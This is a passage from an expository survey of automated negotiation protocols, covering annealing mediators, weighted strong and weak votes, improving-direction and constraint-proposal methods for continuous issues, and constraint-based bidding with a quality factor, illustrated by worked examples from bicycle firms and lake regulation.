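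Klein and colleagues call the result inconclusive, since the best strategy depends on the opponent, but their table is somewhat more encouraging. Tit-for-tat never does worse than annealing, and against a tit-for-tat opponent it scores 50 points more than hill-climbing. Two tit-for-tat agents therefore have no reason to change strategy. Neither do two hill-climbers, because an agent that switched alone would drop from 400 points to 340. If every opponent is either a hill-climber or a tit-for-tat agent, tit-for-tat is the better choice only when the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat agent is above about 55%. The choice then depends on whether an agent trusts its opponent to use tit-for-tat, and the protocol gives it no grounds for that trust.

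The exact threshold is only a rough guide, because the order of the payoffs is more reliable than their size. Two hill-climbers earn 73% as much as two annealers in this table, but their social welfare is 88% as high in the previous one.

An annealer can also start at a lower temperature, so that a hill-climber can't pull it as far. A starting temperature of 3 removed the annealer's disadvantage, but social welfare was then only slightly higher than with two hill-climbers. Refusing large losses protects the annealer from exploitation, but also prevents it from crossing the deeper valleys in its utility function.

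Repeated dealings could also help, because an agent exploited in one negotiation may retaliate in the next. But Klein and colleagues wanted a protocol that works even if the agents never meet again.

### Moving the annealing into the mediator

In their solution, the agents hill-climb and the mediator does the annealing. The mediator sometimes continues from a draft that one or both agents rejected, but does so less often as its temperature falls. Neither agent can avoid this by voting more selfishly, so neither has to volunteer to accept a draft it likes less.

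With plain accept and reject votes, this version did significantly worse than two annealing agents. Suppose one change gives agent 1 eight points and takes two from agent 2, while another gives agent 1 two points and takes eight from agent 2. The first raises social welfare and the second lowers it, but the mediator receives one acceptance and one rejection in both cases.

Klein and colleagues therefore had the agents mark each vote as strong or weak. The mediator turns the votes into numbers and adds them up:

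| Vote | Score |
|---|---|
| Strong accept | 1 |
| Weak accept | 0 |
| Weak reject | −1 |
| Strong reject | −2 |

The mediator accepts a proposal if the total is zero or more. A strong accept can therefore outweigh a weak reject, and the first change in the example passes with a total of 0. The second has a total of −2, so the mediator accepts it only if the annealing rule happens to allow it. The agents set their thresholds so that about half of their acceptances and half of their rejections are strong, because the mediator would learn very little from a mark that an agent used on nearly every vote.

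This protocol averaged about 99% of the best social welfare, and letting agents grade their votes at more than two levels of strength did not improve that result. An agent can gain by exaggerating the strength of its votes, so Klein and colleagues added a parity rule that limits how many more times one agent can override the other than the reverse.

Agents have to trust an annealing mediator more than one that only counts votes, because it ignores some rejections by design, and an agent that has just lost out can't easily tell a random decision from a biased one. The agents also give up their veto over individual changes. In the experiments, the process stopped after a fixed number of proposals, with no final vote on the result. A real negotiation would need a final vote, as at Camp David, because the last draft could leave a party below its reservation value.

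The 99% figure also applies only to pairwise dependencies. Klein and colleagues expect higher-order ones to be harder, and the earlier example of a car with 20 parts shows why. Annealing can move the search away from the all-old car, but every mixture of old and new parts is worth the same, so votes can't guide the search toward the all-new car. A mediator that flips one part at a time would need about a million proposals to reach it by chance.

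### How many drafts it takes

Hill-climbers usually settled after about 100 proposals, while annealing agents needed about 800. In the companion article, runs with an annealing mediator lasted 2,500 proposals. Software can vote on that many drafts in moments, but governments negotiating a treaty would not read them all.

Each vote also gives the mediator some information about the agent's preferences. With four possible votes, this is at most two bits per proposal, or 5,000 bits over 2,500 proposals. That is much less than a full utility function over 10³⁰ contracts would reveal, but a mediator that recorded the votes could learn which clauses an agent cares about most.

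Many proposals are wasted because the mediator changes issues at random. The agents could tell it which issues are closely linked, so that it could concentrate on one cluster at a time. The companion article also describes a version without a mediator that uses far fewer proposals. The two agents start from a random contract and take turns suggesting a change to one issue, presumably the change that helps the proposer most. The other agent votes, and both indicate how strongly they feel. They add up the scores as before, and if the total is negative, they roll dice that both can see to decide whether to accept the change. Each agent starts with two tokens and gives one to the other agent when overriding it. This version also averaged 99% of optimal, after about 200 exchanges. The visible dice remove the need to trust a mediator, although the agents still have to report the strength of their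 preferences honestly.

### More than two parties

Both articles state that the single-text protocol extends directly to any number of parties, since any number can vote on a draft. The rules do allow this, but all the results above come from two agents. If each of N parties likes half of all possible changes, independently of the others, the share that everyone likes is (1/2)^N. The last column below assumes instead that the mediator adds up strong and weak votes as before, and that each party is equally likely to cast any of the four votes.

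| Parties | Changes that everyone likes | Changes with a total score of zero or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 13% | 31% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |

A contract with 100 yes/no issues has only 100 neighbours that differ in one issue. If each party independently prefers half of them to a random first draft, two parties would both like 25 on average, but ten parties would all like only 0.1. In about nine cases out of ten, ten hill-climbers would never get past that draft. Real preferences aren't independent, so parties with shared interests will agree more often than this, and two parties with exactly opposite interests will never agree on a change. The figures also apply only to a random draft, because each party likes fewer than half of the possible changes once the draft is good for it.

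Annealing agents would do better, but they have a similar problem. If they all have the same temperature T, the chance that everyone accepts a proposal is e^(−L/T), where L is the total loss of the parties it would hurt. The other parties' gains don't affect this chance, however large they are. At a temperature of 5, a change that makes two agents lose 5 points each is accepted 14% of the time. If ten agents would lose 5 points each, it is accepted 0.005% of the time.

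Adding up vote strengths takes gains into account, so the last column of the table falls much more slowly. But the parties lose most of their power to block changes. The share of accepted changes that pass over someone's objection rises from a third with two parties to about 99% with ten, at which point the protocol has become a form of weighted voting.

If the bicycle firms' draft is "May, €350, premium", the maker would lose 15 points by moving delivery to March and might mark the change as a weak reject. The assembler would gain 50 and the retailer 60, and both might mark a strong accept. The total is +1, so the mediator moves to "March, €350, premium". This contract has the highest social welfare of all eight, but the maker drops from 50 points to 35, just above its reservation value of 30.

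In *Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback*, Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker ran the single-text protocol with groups of more than two. They note that one hill-climber can block everyone if the first draft suits it. In their alternative, the agents compare each draft with the previous one and answer "better", "worse" or "same". The mediator uses the answers to rank the values of each issue for each agent. If an agent prefers Barcelona to Paris as a holiday destination and likes Paris and Rome equally, the mediator can infer that it prefers Barcelona to Rome without asking. The mediator then estimates a utility for each value and looks for the values whose utilities have the highest product across the agents.

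Five groups of agents planned a party, with six issues and 3,072 possible contracts. Each group negotiated 100 times under each protocol, and the measure of success was the average product of the agents' utilities. With a limit of 50 rounds, the two versions of the feedback protocol did better on average than the hill-climbers and annealers. The annealers improved greatly when the limit was 250 rounds and were ahead when it was 500. One feedback version, which ends with a vote on the mediator's best estimates, needed only about 30 rounds whatever the limit.

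This is useful evidence that annealing can work with more than two parties, but the test was easy. A computer can check all 3,072 contracts one by one, and 500 rounds is enough to try up to a sixth of them. The feedback mediator also assumes that issues are independent. If an agent liked Barcelona only with a five-star hotel, its answers about the city would change with the hotel, and the ranking would be unreliable.

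*Nonlinear negotiation approaches for complex-network optimization* (Marsa-Maestre, Gimenez-Guzman and colleagues, 2019) tested much larger problems with realistic dependencies. Two internet providers had to choose one of 11 channels for each of up to 100 Wi-Fi access points, and each provider owned half of the access points. A model of radio interference determined the utilities. The mediator changed one channel at a time, and the providers either both used hill climbing or both used simulated annealing. The study covered 600 simulated networks.

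On the smallest networks, the two strategies did equally well. On the largest, with 100 access points and 500 connected devices, annealing produced 8% to 11% more social welfare than hill-climbing, depending on the layout. It also took roughly a tenth of the time of a conventional optimizer that had full information about both providers, and did 9% to 10% better, so an optimality rate based on that optimizer would exceed 100%.

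Marsa-Maestre and colleagues did not pair an annealing provider with a hill-climbing one, so their results don't show whether the prisoner's dilemma also arises on real networks. They used only two providers, partly because there are more two-party studies to compare with. An apartment building where every household runs its own router would have dozens of parties, each with a veto.

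## Searching for joint gains over continuous issues

The single-text mediators described above change an issue at random and then ask whether the parties like the result. But many issues, such as a price, a delivery date or the water level of a lake, are *continuous*. They can change by any small amount, so a mediator can first ask each party which way it would like the draft to move and then look for a change that helps everyone. *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999) develops this procedure, known as the *method of improving directions*, for two parties. *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) extends it to larger groups.

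### How the mediator improves a draft

The mediator starts from any possible contract and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the direction in which each party would most like the draft to move.
2. It combines these into one compromise direction.
3. It asks each party how far to go in that direction, and moves the draft by the shortest distance that any of them names.

As Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and Koskinen explain in *An E-learning Module on Negotiation Analysis*, the mediator gets the information it needs for the first and third steps by asking the parties, "Which one of these points do you prefer, A or B?" The parties therefore don't have to state a utility function.

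With two issues, such as price and date, the possible directions form a circle around the draft. If A and B lie a short distance from the draft on opposite sides, the party's choice between them rules out half of the circle. A second question can halve what remains, and after six answers the mediator knows the party's preferred direction to within about six degrees. More issues need more questions. A and B should be neither too close nor too far apart, because people can't tell nearly identical contracts apart, and comparing distant ones gives little information about the slope of the party's utility at the draft.

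With two parties, the compromise direction bisects the angle between the two preferred directions. This treats the parties equally in one sense, but the angle depends on the units. A mediator that measures delivery in weeks instead of days will generally choose a different compromise.

*An Improved Two-Party Negotiation Over Continues Issues Method Secure Against Manipulatory Behavior* (Barzanti and Mastroleo, 2012) gives an example based on a model of shared fishing. Two countries share 10 units of fish, and each values both its own catch and the stock left in the sea. The first draft agreement lets them catch 5 and 4 units, which leaves 1. The method ends with catches of about 1.1 and 1.3, which leave 7.6. The first country's utility rises from 1.6 to 8.2, and the second's from 1.4 to 5.0.

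### When a joint improvement exists

The *gradient* of a party's utility function, written ∇uᵢ(x), is the direction in which its utility rises fastest from contract x. Its entries are the slopes of the utility for each issue. If the draft moves a short way in direction d, party i gains when the product d·∇uᵢ(x) is positive, so d is *jointly improving* when

d·∇uᵢ(x) > 0 for every party i

For two parties, the bisector of their gradients meets this condition unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. The gains can be small, though. If the gradients are 170 degrees apart, each party gains only 9% as fast as it would in its own preferred direction.

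The choice is harder with three parties because adding up their preferred directions can give a direction that hurts one of them. Suppose two parties want to move in direction (1, 0) and the third wants (−0.6, 0.8). The sum is (1.4, 0.8), and its dot product with the third party's direction is −0.84 + 0.64 = −0.2, so the third party loses. Direction (1, 2) would help all three. A mediator can find such a direction by taking the shortest weighted average of the parties' preferred directions, which here is (0.2, 0.4) and points the same way as (1, 2).

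If the shortest average has a length of zero, no jointly improving direction exists. In general, there is none exactly when some weights wᵢ, none negative and not all zero, give

w₁∇u₁(x) + w₂∇u₂(x) + … + wₘ∇uₘ(x) = 0

This is Gordan's theorem. Half of it is easy to check. If d helped every party, its dot product with the left-hand side would be positive, but that product is zero because the left-hand side is zero.

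The theorem also helps to show how often a group can improve a draft. If the parties' gradients point in random, independent directions, a standard result in geometry gives the chance that a jointly improving direction exists:

| Parties | 2 issues | 5 issues | 10 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 50% | 100% |

These chances are much better than for a mediator that flips one yes/no issue at a time, because here the mediator can adjust every issue at once. When there are no more parties than issues, they can nearly always find a joint gain. As before, the figures apply only to a random first draft.

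### A worked example

Suppose three parties negotiate over two continuous issues, and each party's utility is minus the squared distance from the contract to that party's ideal point. The ideal points of parties 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), respectively. The gradient of a party's utility is then twice the vector from the current contract to its ideal point.

At a first draft of (4, 4), the three parties' gradients are (−8, −8), (0, −8) and (−8, 0). The direction (−1, −1) has positive dot products with them (16, 8 and 8), so moving that way helps everyone. Party 1 would keep gaining until (0, 0), but parties 2 and 3 stop gaining at (2, 2), so the mediator stops there.

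At (2, 2), the gradients are (−4, −4), (4, −4) and (−4, 4). The gradients of parties 2 and 3 cancel, so weights of 0, 1 and 1 satisfy the equation above and no joint gain remains. Every party has a utility of −8, up from −32, −16 and −16.

This contract doesn't have the highest social welfare. The sum of the utilities is −24 at (2, 2) but about −21.3 at (1.33, 1.33), where party 1 would gain 4.4 points and the other two would lose 0.9 each. The method can't make that move because it never makes one party worse off to give another a larger gain.

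The result also depends on the first draft. If the mediator starts at (4, 2) and moves in the same direction, it stops at (3, 1), where the utilities are −10, −2 and −18. The first draft favours party 2, and so does the resulting agreement. If the first draft is party 1's ideal point, the mediator can't move.

### When the search stops too early

Whether the stopping point is Pareto-optimal depends on the shape of the utility functions. A function is *concave* if a contract halfway between two others is always worth at least the average of the two. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any other contract y,

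uᵢ(y) ≤ uᵢ(x) + ∇uᵢ(x)·(y − x)

When each party's inequality is multiplied by that party's weight and the results are added, the gradient terms cancel. No contract can then have a higher weighted sum of utilities than x, so none can be better than x for every party, which makes x *weakly Pareto-optimal*. *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations* (Vo and Padgham, 2007) reports that Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen proved that their drafts converge to a weakly Pareto-optimal contract, provided the drafts remain bounded and inside the set of possible contracts.

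A weakly Pareto-optimal contract can still leave room to help some parties without hurting the others. Suppose the delivery date is the only open issue, the assembler is equally happy with any date in March, and the maker would prefer 20 March to the current date of 10 March. Moving the date would help the maker without hurting the assembler, but no change helps both, so a search for gains to everyone stops at 10 March. If all the weights are positive, the contract is fully Pareto-optimal, so this can't happen. It can't happen in the worked example either, even though party 1's weight is zero, because those utility functions have no flat stretches.

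If the utility functions are not concave, the equation may hold at an agreement that no small change would improve for every party, even though a larger change would. Suppose a retailer wants delivery in March for the spring season or, preferably, in September for Christmas, and has little use for dates in between. The manufacturer prefers later dates. Both would be better off with September than March, but a small delay from March hurts the retailer, so a search that reaches March stops there. This is common with the rugged utility functions described earlier.

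The search can also end at the boundary of the contract space. Two firms may both want delivery before 1 March, but the warehouse does not open until then. At that date, both firms' utility gradients point towards earlier delivery, so they do not cancel, but earlier delivery is outside the set of possible contracts.

### Constraint proposals

*Generating Pareto Solutions in a Two-Party Setting* (Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 1999) describes *constraint proposal methods*, another way to find an efficient contract. The mediator picks a plane through the contract space, or a line if there are only two issues, and asks each party for its favourite contract on it. If the parties choose different contracts, the mediator tilts the plane and asks again. The constraint is artificial, since the parties could agree to a contract off the plane.

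When the issues are price and delivery date, the line works like an exchange rate. The mediator might propose that each week of earlier delivery adds €10 to the price, and ask both firms which date they would choose at that rate. If they choose different dates, the mediator changes the rate.

Parties 2 and 3 from the worked example can show how this converges. Suppose they negotiate without party 1, and the mediator draws lines through the contract (3, 3):

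| Slope of the line | Party 2 chooses | Party 3 chooses | Distance between choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | (2.6, 2.8) | (1, 2) | 1.8 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |

At its favourite contract on a line, a party can't gain by moving along the line, so its utility gradient is perpendicular to the line. When both parties choose the same contract, their gradients are either directly opposed or point the same way. If they are opposed and the utilities are concave, the contract is Pareto-optimal. If they point the same way, both parties would gain by moving off the line in that direction, and the mediator needs a line through a different starting point.

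Under improving directions, every accepted draft is better than the last, so the parties can stop early and keep their gains, whereas constraint proposals produce no agreement until the choices coincide. Each question in constraint proposals is also harder, because a party must choose the best contract on a whole plane rather than choose between two options, but the parties never have to judge tiny changes to a draft. If every plane passes through the starting contract, the final agreement can't be worse than that contract for anyone, because each party could have chosen it.

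Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and colleagues used numerical examples to test several rules for adjusting the plane, with both precise and imprecise answers. *Constraint proposed method for computing Pareto solutions in multi-party negotiations* (2001) extends the approach to larger groups. One shared plane is not enough for these groups because three gradients can cancel without lying along the same line. *Generating Pareto-optimal boundary points in multiparty negotiations using constraint proposal method* (2001) covers negotiations where real limits restrict the possible contracts.

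### Versions for software agents

A software agent can calculate its gradient and send it directly to the mediator, without a series of comparisons. Vo and Padgham designed a protocol of this kind for two agents whose contracts include both continuous issues and issues with a fixed list of values. The mediator first settles the fixed-list issues, using the utilities the agents submit for them, and then improves the continuous ones step by step.

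To avoid starting from a draft that favors one agent, the mediator asks each agent for its best, worst and middling value on every continuous issue. It uses the answers to pick two candidate values, adds random values between them and asks both agents to rate all the candidates. The first draft uses the value that the two agents rate most similarly.

From there, the mediator moves along the bisector of the agents' gradients if they are less than 90 degrees apart. At wider angles, Vo and Padgham doubt that the bisector is safe for both agents. This seems too cautious for drafts away from the edge of the contract space, since a short enough step along the bisector still helps both. They instead hold one agent's utility constant while raising the other's. The mediator moves the draft along a tangent to the first agent's *indifference curve*, the set of contracts that the agent likes equally,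 and then corrects it back onto the curve. It tracks past gains to decide which agent should benefit next. This method also works at the edge of the contract space, where the bisector may point outside.

Vo and Padgham prove that their drafts, if bounded, converge to a weakly Pareto-optimal contract on the continuous issues, but they report no experiments. They also assume that issues are independent, and even then their two-stage method can prevent agents from trading a concession on an issue settled in the first stage for one on an issue left to the second. For example, if the first stage settled on premium cells for the electric bicycle, the firms could no longer make their profitable exchange of standard cells for March delivery.

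Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2014) designed a mediated approach for more than two agents. It starts from the status quo and searches for contracts that all the agents prefer, while keeping the difference between their gains as small as possible. It also aims for Pareto-efficiency, because keeping the status quo would give every agent an equal gain of zero. In their experiments, the outcomes were Pareto-efficient and close to the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smallest gain.

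This rule divides the improvement fairly but doesn't correct an unfair starting point. In the worked example, the move from (4, 2) to (3, 1) gives parties 2 and 3 equal gains of 2 points, but party 2 still ends with −2 and party 3 with −18.

### What the other party can learn

The parties reveal minimal private information to the mediator when they answer a few comparisons, as the 1999 article on improving directions states, but the mediator's announcements can reveal more to the other party. Barzanti and Mastroleo point out that, with two parties, each can calculate the other's preferred direction from its own and the compromise direction. In the fishing example, if one country already knows the general formula for the other's utility function, it can work out the whole function from a single announcement. Barzanti and Mastroleo also show that a party can gain by misreporting its preferences.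 With three or more parties, each party can usually recover only a combination of the others' directions from a single announcement.

### How people managed the questions

*Multiobjective development of lake regulation policies* (Hannus, 1997) describes the first practical test of improving directions. Environmental authorities, experts and students took part in the test, which concerned how to regulate the water levels of two Finnish lakes, Konnivesi and Ruotsalainen. It went fairly smoothly, and the participants produced consistent results. An earlier stage of the same procedure required estimates of value functions, which assign a value to each level of an impact. Hannus found that these estimates were difficult to make and therefore unreliable, which supports asking for comparisons instead.

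The test did not produce a policy. Participants judged the alternatives using preliminary estimates of their effects, and the experiment left out the final stage, a conference to choose among the new alternatives. Hämäläinen, Kettunen and colleagues (1999), in *Towards Decision and Negotiation Support in Multi-Stakeholder Development of Lake Regulation Policy*, also tested the method on a Finnish lake and river system, but in role-playing experiments. People who actually fished in the lake or owned houses on its shore might have answered differently from the role-players.

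The same research group put the method online as a program called Joint Gains, which became part of a public website. *Decisionarium* (Hämäläinen, 2003) describes the site. Users define the parties and the issues, answer the mediator's comparison questions and can chat with each other. When the program finds a candidate, it asks everyone whether they prefer it to the current draft, and replaces the draft only if they all do. This check makes a mistaken answer more likely to stall the negotiation than to produce a bad agreement.

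Stalling was a problem when students used the program in a web course in November 2002. They played a buyer and a seller negotiating over price and delivery time, and only 3 of 14 sessions converged reasonably towards a Pareto-optimal contract. Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and Koskinen traced the failures to irrational answers. The students noticed that something was wrong but couldn't explain it. They had no instructor to check that they understood their roles, and four played both sides alone.

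The mediator builds on every answer, so mistakes like these affect later steps. If it narrows down a direction by halving the circle, one wrong early answer removes the half containing the party's preferred direction, and later answers can't restore it unless the mediator repeats some questions. The buyer and seller negotiated only two issues, and contracts with more issues would give people more chances to make such mistakes. A software agent would answer consistently, but it would first need a utility function from its owner, which the comparisons were meant to make unnecessary.

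## Bidding for regions of the contract space

Utility functions made of weighted constraints have no slopes, so a mediator can't ask the parties which way they would like a draft to move. In the bidding protocol that Ito and colleagues designed for such functions in 2007, each party searches its own utility function in private and bids for boxes in the contract space instead of reacting to a draft.

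### From random samples to bids

The protocol has four steps:

1. Each agent picks a fixed number of contracts at random.
2. Starting from each of these samples, the agent uses simulated annealing on its own utility function to find a better contract nearby.
3. For each improved contract, the agent lists the constraints that the contract satisfies and works out the box where they all overlap. This box is a *bid*, and the agent sends it to the mediator together with its utility.
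4. The mediator combines one bid from each agent in every possible way. It keeps the combinations whose boxes share at least one contract, and chooses the one with the highest total utility.

Annealing is safer for the agents here than in single-text mediation, where an annealer accepted worse drafts in public and a hill-climber could exploit it. Each agent now anneals alone, before anyone has proposed anything, so temporarily accepting a worse contract does it no harm. An agent needs a good collection of peaks rather than its single best contract, which can be NP-hard to find. It starts from many random contracts because a single search usually finds only a peak near its starting point.

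Lopez-Carmona and colleagues run the annealing for 30 steps from a starting temperature of 30, settings that worked best in earlier tests. At that temperature, an agent accepts a loss of 30 points 37% of the time. Their agents also discard any bid worth less than their reservation value. Each party would therefore accept any contract in its bids, so the mediator can declare a deal without a final vote.

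### An overlap worked out by hand

Suppose the three bicycle firms are negotiating over two issues, a delivery date in March and a battery price between €300 and €350. The retailer has three constraints:

- 40 points for delivery by 20 March at a price of up to €320
- 15 points for delivery on or after 10 March
- 20 points for delivery on or after 25 March

One of the retailer's searches ends at 14 March and €315. This contract satisfies the first two constraints, which overlap from 10 to 20 March at prices up to €320, so the retailer bids that box with a utility of 55. Another search ends at 27 March and €340, which satisfies the last two constraints. They overlap from 25 to 31 March at any price, which gives a second bid worth 35. The other two firms produce their bids in the same way:

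| Bid | Delivery | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker 1 | 15–22 March | €310–350 | 55 |
| Maker 2 | 24–31 March | €330–350 | 75 |
| Assembler 1 | 5–18 March | €300–330 | 60 |
| Assembler 2 | 21–28 March | €300–335 | 40 |
| Retailer 1 | 10–20 March | €300–320 | 55 |
| Retailer 2 | 25–31 March | €300–350 | 35 |

Two bids from each of three firms make eight combinations. To check the three bids numbered 1, the mediator takes the latest starting date (15 March) and the earliest closing date (18 March), then the highest minimum price (€310) and the lowest maximum price (€320). The boxes therefore overlap from 15 to 18 March at €310 to €320, with a total utility of 55 + 60 + 55 = 170. The three bids numbered 2 overlap from 25 to 28 March at €330 to €335, with a total utility of 150. In each of the other six combinations, at least two boxes do not overlap.

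The mediator chooses the first overlap, which contains 44 contracts if prices are in whole euros. The bids don't rank these contracts, so the mediator can pick any of them, such as 16 March at €315.

The declared utilities are minimums, because a contract in a box satisfies all the constraints that define the box and may satisfy others that make it worth more to the bidder. The mediator can also miss a better deal if one of the parties never found the relevant peak in its utility function.

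### Why the bids have to fit together

In a combinatorial auction, the auctioneer also looks for the set of bids with the highest total, but can't sell the same item twice, so the winning bids must not overlap. In the negotiation, the winning bids must all overlap, because every party will be bound by the same contract.

This makes failure much more likely than in an auction. An auctioneer can always sell something to somebody, and an extra bidder can only raise the best total or leave it unchanged. In the negotiation, each extra party needs a bid that fits with everyone else's. If the bicycle firms added a shipping company that could deliver only in the first week of March, both overlaps would disappear and the talks would fail.

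The protocol of Lopez-Carmona and colleagues has a single round, so the parties can't adjust their bids after a near miss. If the assembler's first bid had ended on 14 March instead of 18 March, it would have missed the maker's first bid by one day. The mediator would have chosen the second overlap, and the group would have lost 20 points.

### Results and the limit on bids

In experiments by Ito and colleagues, the bidding protocol did substantially better than existing methods on large problems with nonlinear utility functions. One likely reason is that the mediator can compare distant peaks directly, without having to lead the parties from one to another through contracts they dislike.

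The main cost is the number of combinations. If each of m agents sends b bids, there are bᵐ combinations. Ito and colleagues limited the total to about 6.4 million, so each agent could send at most the m-th root of 6.4 million bids:

| Agents | Bids per agent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,530 |
| 3 | 186 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 |

The 6.4 million checks are a worst case. A mediator can first compare the bids of two agents and drop every pair that doesn't overlap, which rules out all larger combinations containing that pair. But the limit has to be set before the bids arrive, when nobody knows how many pairs will be dropped.

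Because the number of bids is limited, agents that sample more contracts may reach agreement less often. An agent that takes few samples finds few peaks, so its bids include mediocre ones. With many samples, it finds more high peaks than it can report and fills its quota with them. These bids are better for the agent, but high peaks are often narrow, and the other agents have no particular reason to share its favourites. The mediocre bids left out may cover wider regions, and so be more likely to overlap with another agent's bids.

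The limit probably also explains much of the 40% failure rate mentioned earlier for five agents, since each could send only 23 bids.

### How likely the bids are to meet

Lopez-Carmona and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of a deal, assuming that the parties place their bids at random and independently. They print it as a long sum with alternating signs, but it is equal to

P(deal) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

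Suppose one contract is drawn at random from each party's bids. K is the number of different possible draws, which is the product of the numbers of contracts covered by each party's bids. The probability that all the contracts in a draw are the same is p. With N possible contracts and m parties, p = 1/Nᵐ⁻¹, because the first party's contract can be anything and each of the others must match it. A draw fails to produce a deal with probability 1 − p, and all K draws fail with probability (1 − p)^K.

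In the table below, there are 100 possible contracts and each party's bids cover 20 of them. In the last column, each party's 20 contracts form a single 4 × 5 box instead of being scattered. Each box is placed at random within a 10 × 10 grid of the 100 contracts, always in the same orientation.

| Parties | p | K | Chance of a deal | Chance with one box each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/100 | 400 | 98% | 71% |
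| 3 | 1/10,000 | 8,000 | 55% | 44% |
| 4 | 1/1,000,000 | 160,000 | 15% | 25% |

The formula is too optimistic for two parties because boxes that overlap tend to share several contracts, which leaves more cases in which they share none. It is too pessimistic for four because a box that has to fit inside the grid is likely to cover part of the middle, where other boxes are also likely to be. Real bids also aren't random, so the bids of parties with opposite interests will overlap less often than in the table, and those of parties with similar interests more often. In both columns, though, a party willing to accept a fifth of all contracts is flexible enough for a two-party negotiation but not for a four-party one.

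The formula also shows that wider bids make a deal much more likely. In the earlier example of a million contracts over six issues, suppose four parties each send 50 bids, and each bid allows two of the ten values on every issue. Each bid contains 64 contracts, so a party covers at most 3,200, and the chance of a deal is about 0.01%. If each bid allows four values on every issue, it contains 4,096 contracts, a party can cover up to 204,800, and a deal is almost certain.

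### Building bids from the list of constraints

Narrow constraints cause problems even before the mediator receives any bids. In the example with a million contracts, a random sample has a 1 in 15,625 chance of landing in a particular box of 64, and utility is flat around the box, so simulated annealing has nothing to guide it toward the box. Marsá-Maestre and López-Carmona found that bidding by simulated annealing becomes drastically less effective when utility functions are highly nonlinear.

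An agent already has a list of its own constraints, so it can look for groups that overlap without sampling contracts at all. The best group is the solution to the maximum weight independent set problem described earlier, in which constraints are nodes and an edge joins two constraints that conflict. The problem is NP-hard, but Lopez-Carmona and colleagues use a fast approximate method in which neighbouring nodes exchange messages:

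1. Each node starts by sending its weight to all its neighbours.
2. In each later round, a node's message to a neighbour is its own weight minus the messages it has just received from its other neighbours, or zero if the result is negative.
3. A node belongs to the chosen group if its weight is greater than the sum of the messages it receives.
4. The rounds continue until the group stops changing or a time limit is reached.

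In the earlier example with two issues, C1 is worth 5, C2 is worth 10 and C3 is worth 12, and C3 conflicts with both of the others. In the first exchange, C3 receives messages of 5 and 10 and sends 12 to each neighbour. In the next round, its message to C1 falls to 12 − 10 = 2 and its message to C2 falls to 12 − 5 = 7. C1 and C2 send 5 and 10 again, because they have no other neighbours. C1 now qualifies because 5 is more than 2, and C2 qualifies because 10 is more than 7. C3 doesn't, because 12 is less than 5 + 10 = 15. The method therefore selects C1 and C2, the group with the highest total, 15.

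The method always gives the same answer for the same constraints, so an agent that ran it on its full list would have only one bid. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues therefore run it many times, each on a random selection of the agent's constraints. This should also tend to make the bids wider, because a box built from a few constraints doesn't have to satisfy the rest.

### Balancing utility against width

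Finding more peaks doesn't help if all of them are too narrow to meet anyone else's. Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues, in *Balancing Utility and Deal Probability for Auction-based Negotiations*, therefore proposed that agents should choose bids for their chance of success as well as their utility. The *quality factor* of a bid is

Q = u^α × v^(1−α)

where u is the bid's utility, v is its volume (the number of contracts it contains) and α is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with α = 1 considers only utility, and an agent with α = 0 considers only volume.

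Suppose an agent is choosing between a narrow bid, worth 100 points and containing 64 contracts, and a wide bid, worth 60 points and containing 4,096. With α = 0.5, the narrow bid has a quality of 80 and the wide one about 496, so the agent prefers the wide bid. It prefers the narrow one only when α is above about 0.89.

Choosing α = 0.5 has a theoretical justification. Under the same assumptions of randomness, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues show that an agent's expected utility depends on the sum of u × v over its bids. A wide bid yields less utility if it succeeds but is proportionally more likely to succeed. With α = 0.5, Q is the square root of u × v, so it ranks bids in the same order as u × v.

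The experiment used six agents, all with the same α, and six issues. The table shows the median optimality rate, measured by the Nash product. A short correlation length means a rugged utility function, and 0% means that at least half of the negotiations failed.

| Correlation length | Annealing, α = 0 | Annealing, α = 0.5 | Independent sets, α = 0.5 | Either method, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
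| 2.8 | 33% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 3.1 | 53% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 77% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 4.3 | 86% | 91% | 97% | 0% |
| 4.6 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On smooth utility functions, agents that consider only utility do perfectly well. At a correlation length of 4.3 or less, the same agents usually fail to agree. The quality factor solves this problem for both methods at 4.3, but below that, agents that use annealing can reach a deal only by ignoring utility and choosing the widest regions. Independent sets work better there, probably because they don't depend on a lucky sample. Even so, 48% on the most rugged functions is poor for a negotiation with only six issues.

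The best value of α was usually higher than 0.5. Independent sets did best on the most rugged functions with α = 0.6, which raised the rate from 48% to 55%. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues attribute the difference to the theory's assumption that utility functions have no structure. The number of issues probably matters too. Halving a bid's width on every issue divides its volume by 4 with two issues but by 64 with six, while its utility may change by a similar amount. An α that balances utility and volume in a small negotiation could therefore give volume too much weight in a larger one. A selfish agent may also prefer a higher α than is good for the group.

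### A mediator that samples combinations

The limit on bids remains a problem even if the agents choose their bids well. With six agents, each can send only 13 bids. Marsá-Maestre and López-Carmona proposed having the mediator search the combinations at random instead of checking all of them. The agents can then send as many bids as they like, and the mediator examines as many combinations as it has time for.

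In the version Lopez-Carmona and colleagues describe, the mediator is more likely to pick bids with a high quality factor, because a blind random search would waste most of its effort. It collects the overlaps it finds and chooses the one with the highest Nash product. They report that the quality factor, used by both the agents and the mediator, allowed negotiations with up to 14 agents and 20 issues, with high optimality and few failures. Under the old limit, 14 agents could have sent at most three bids each.

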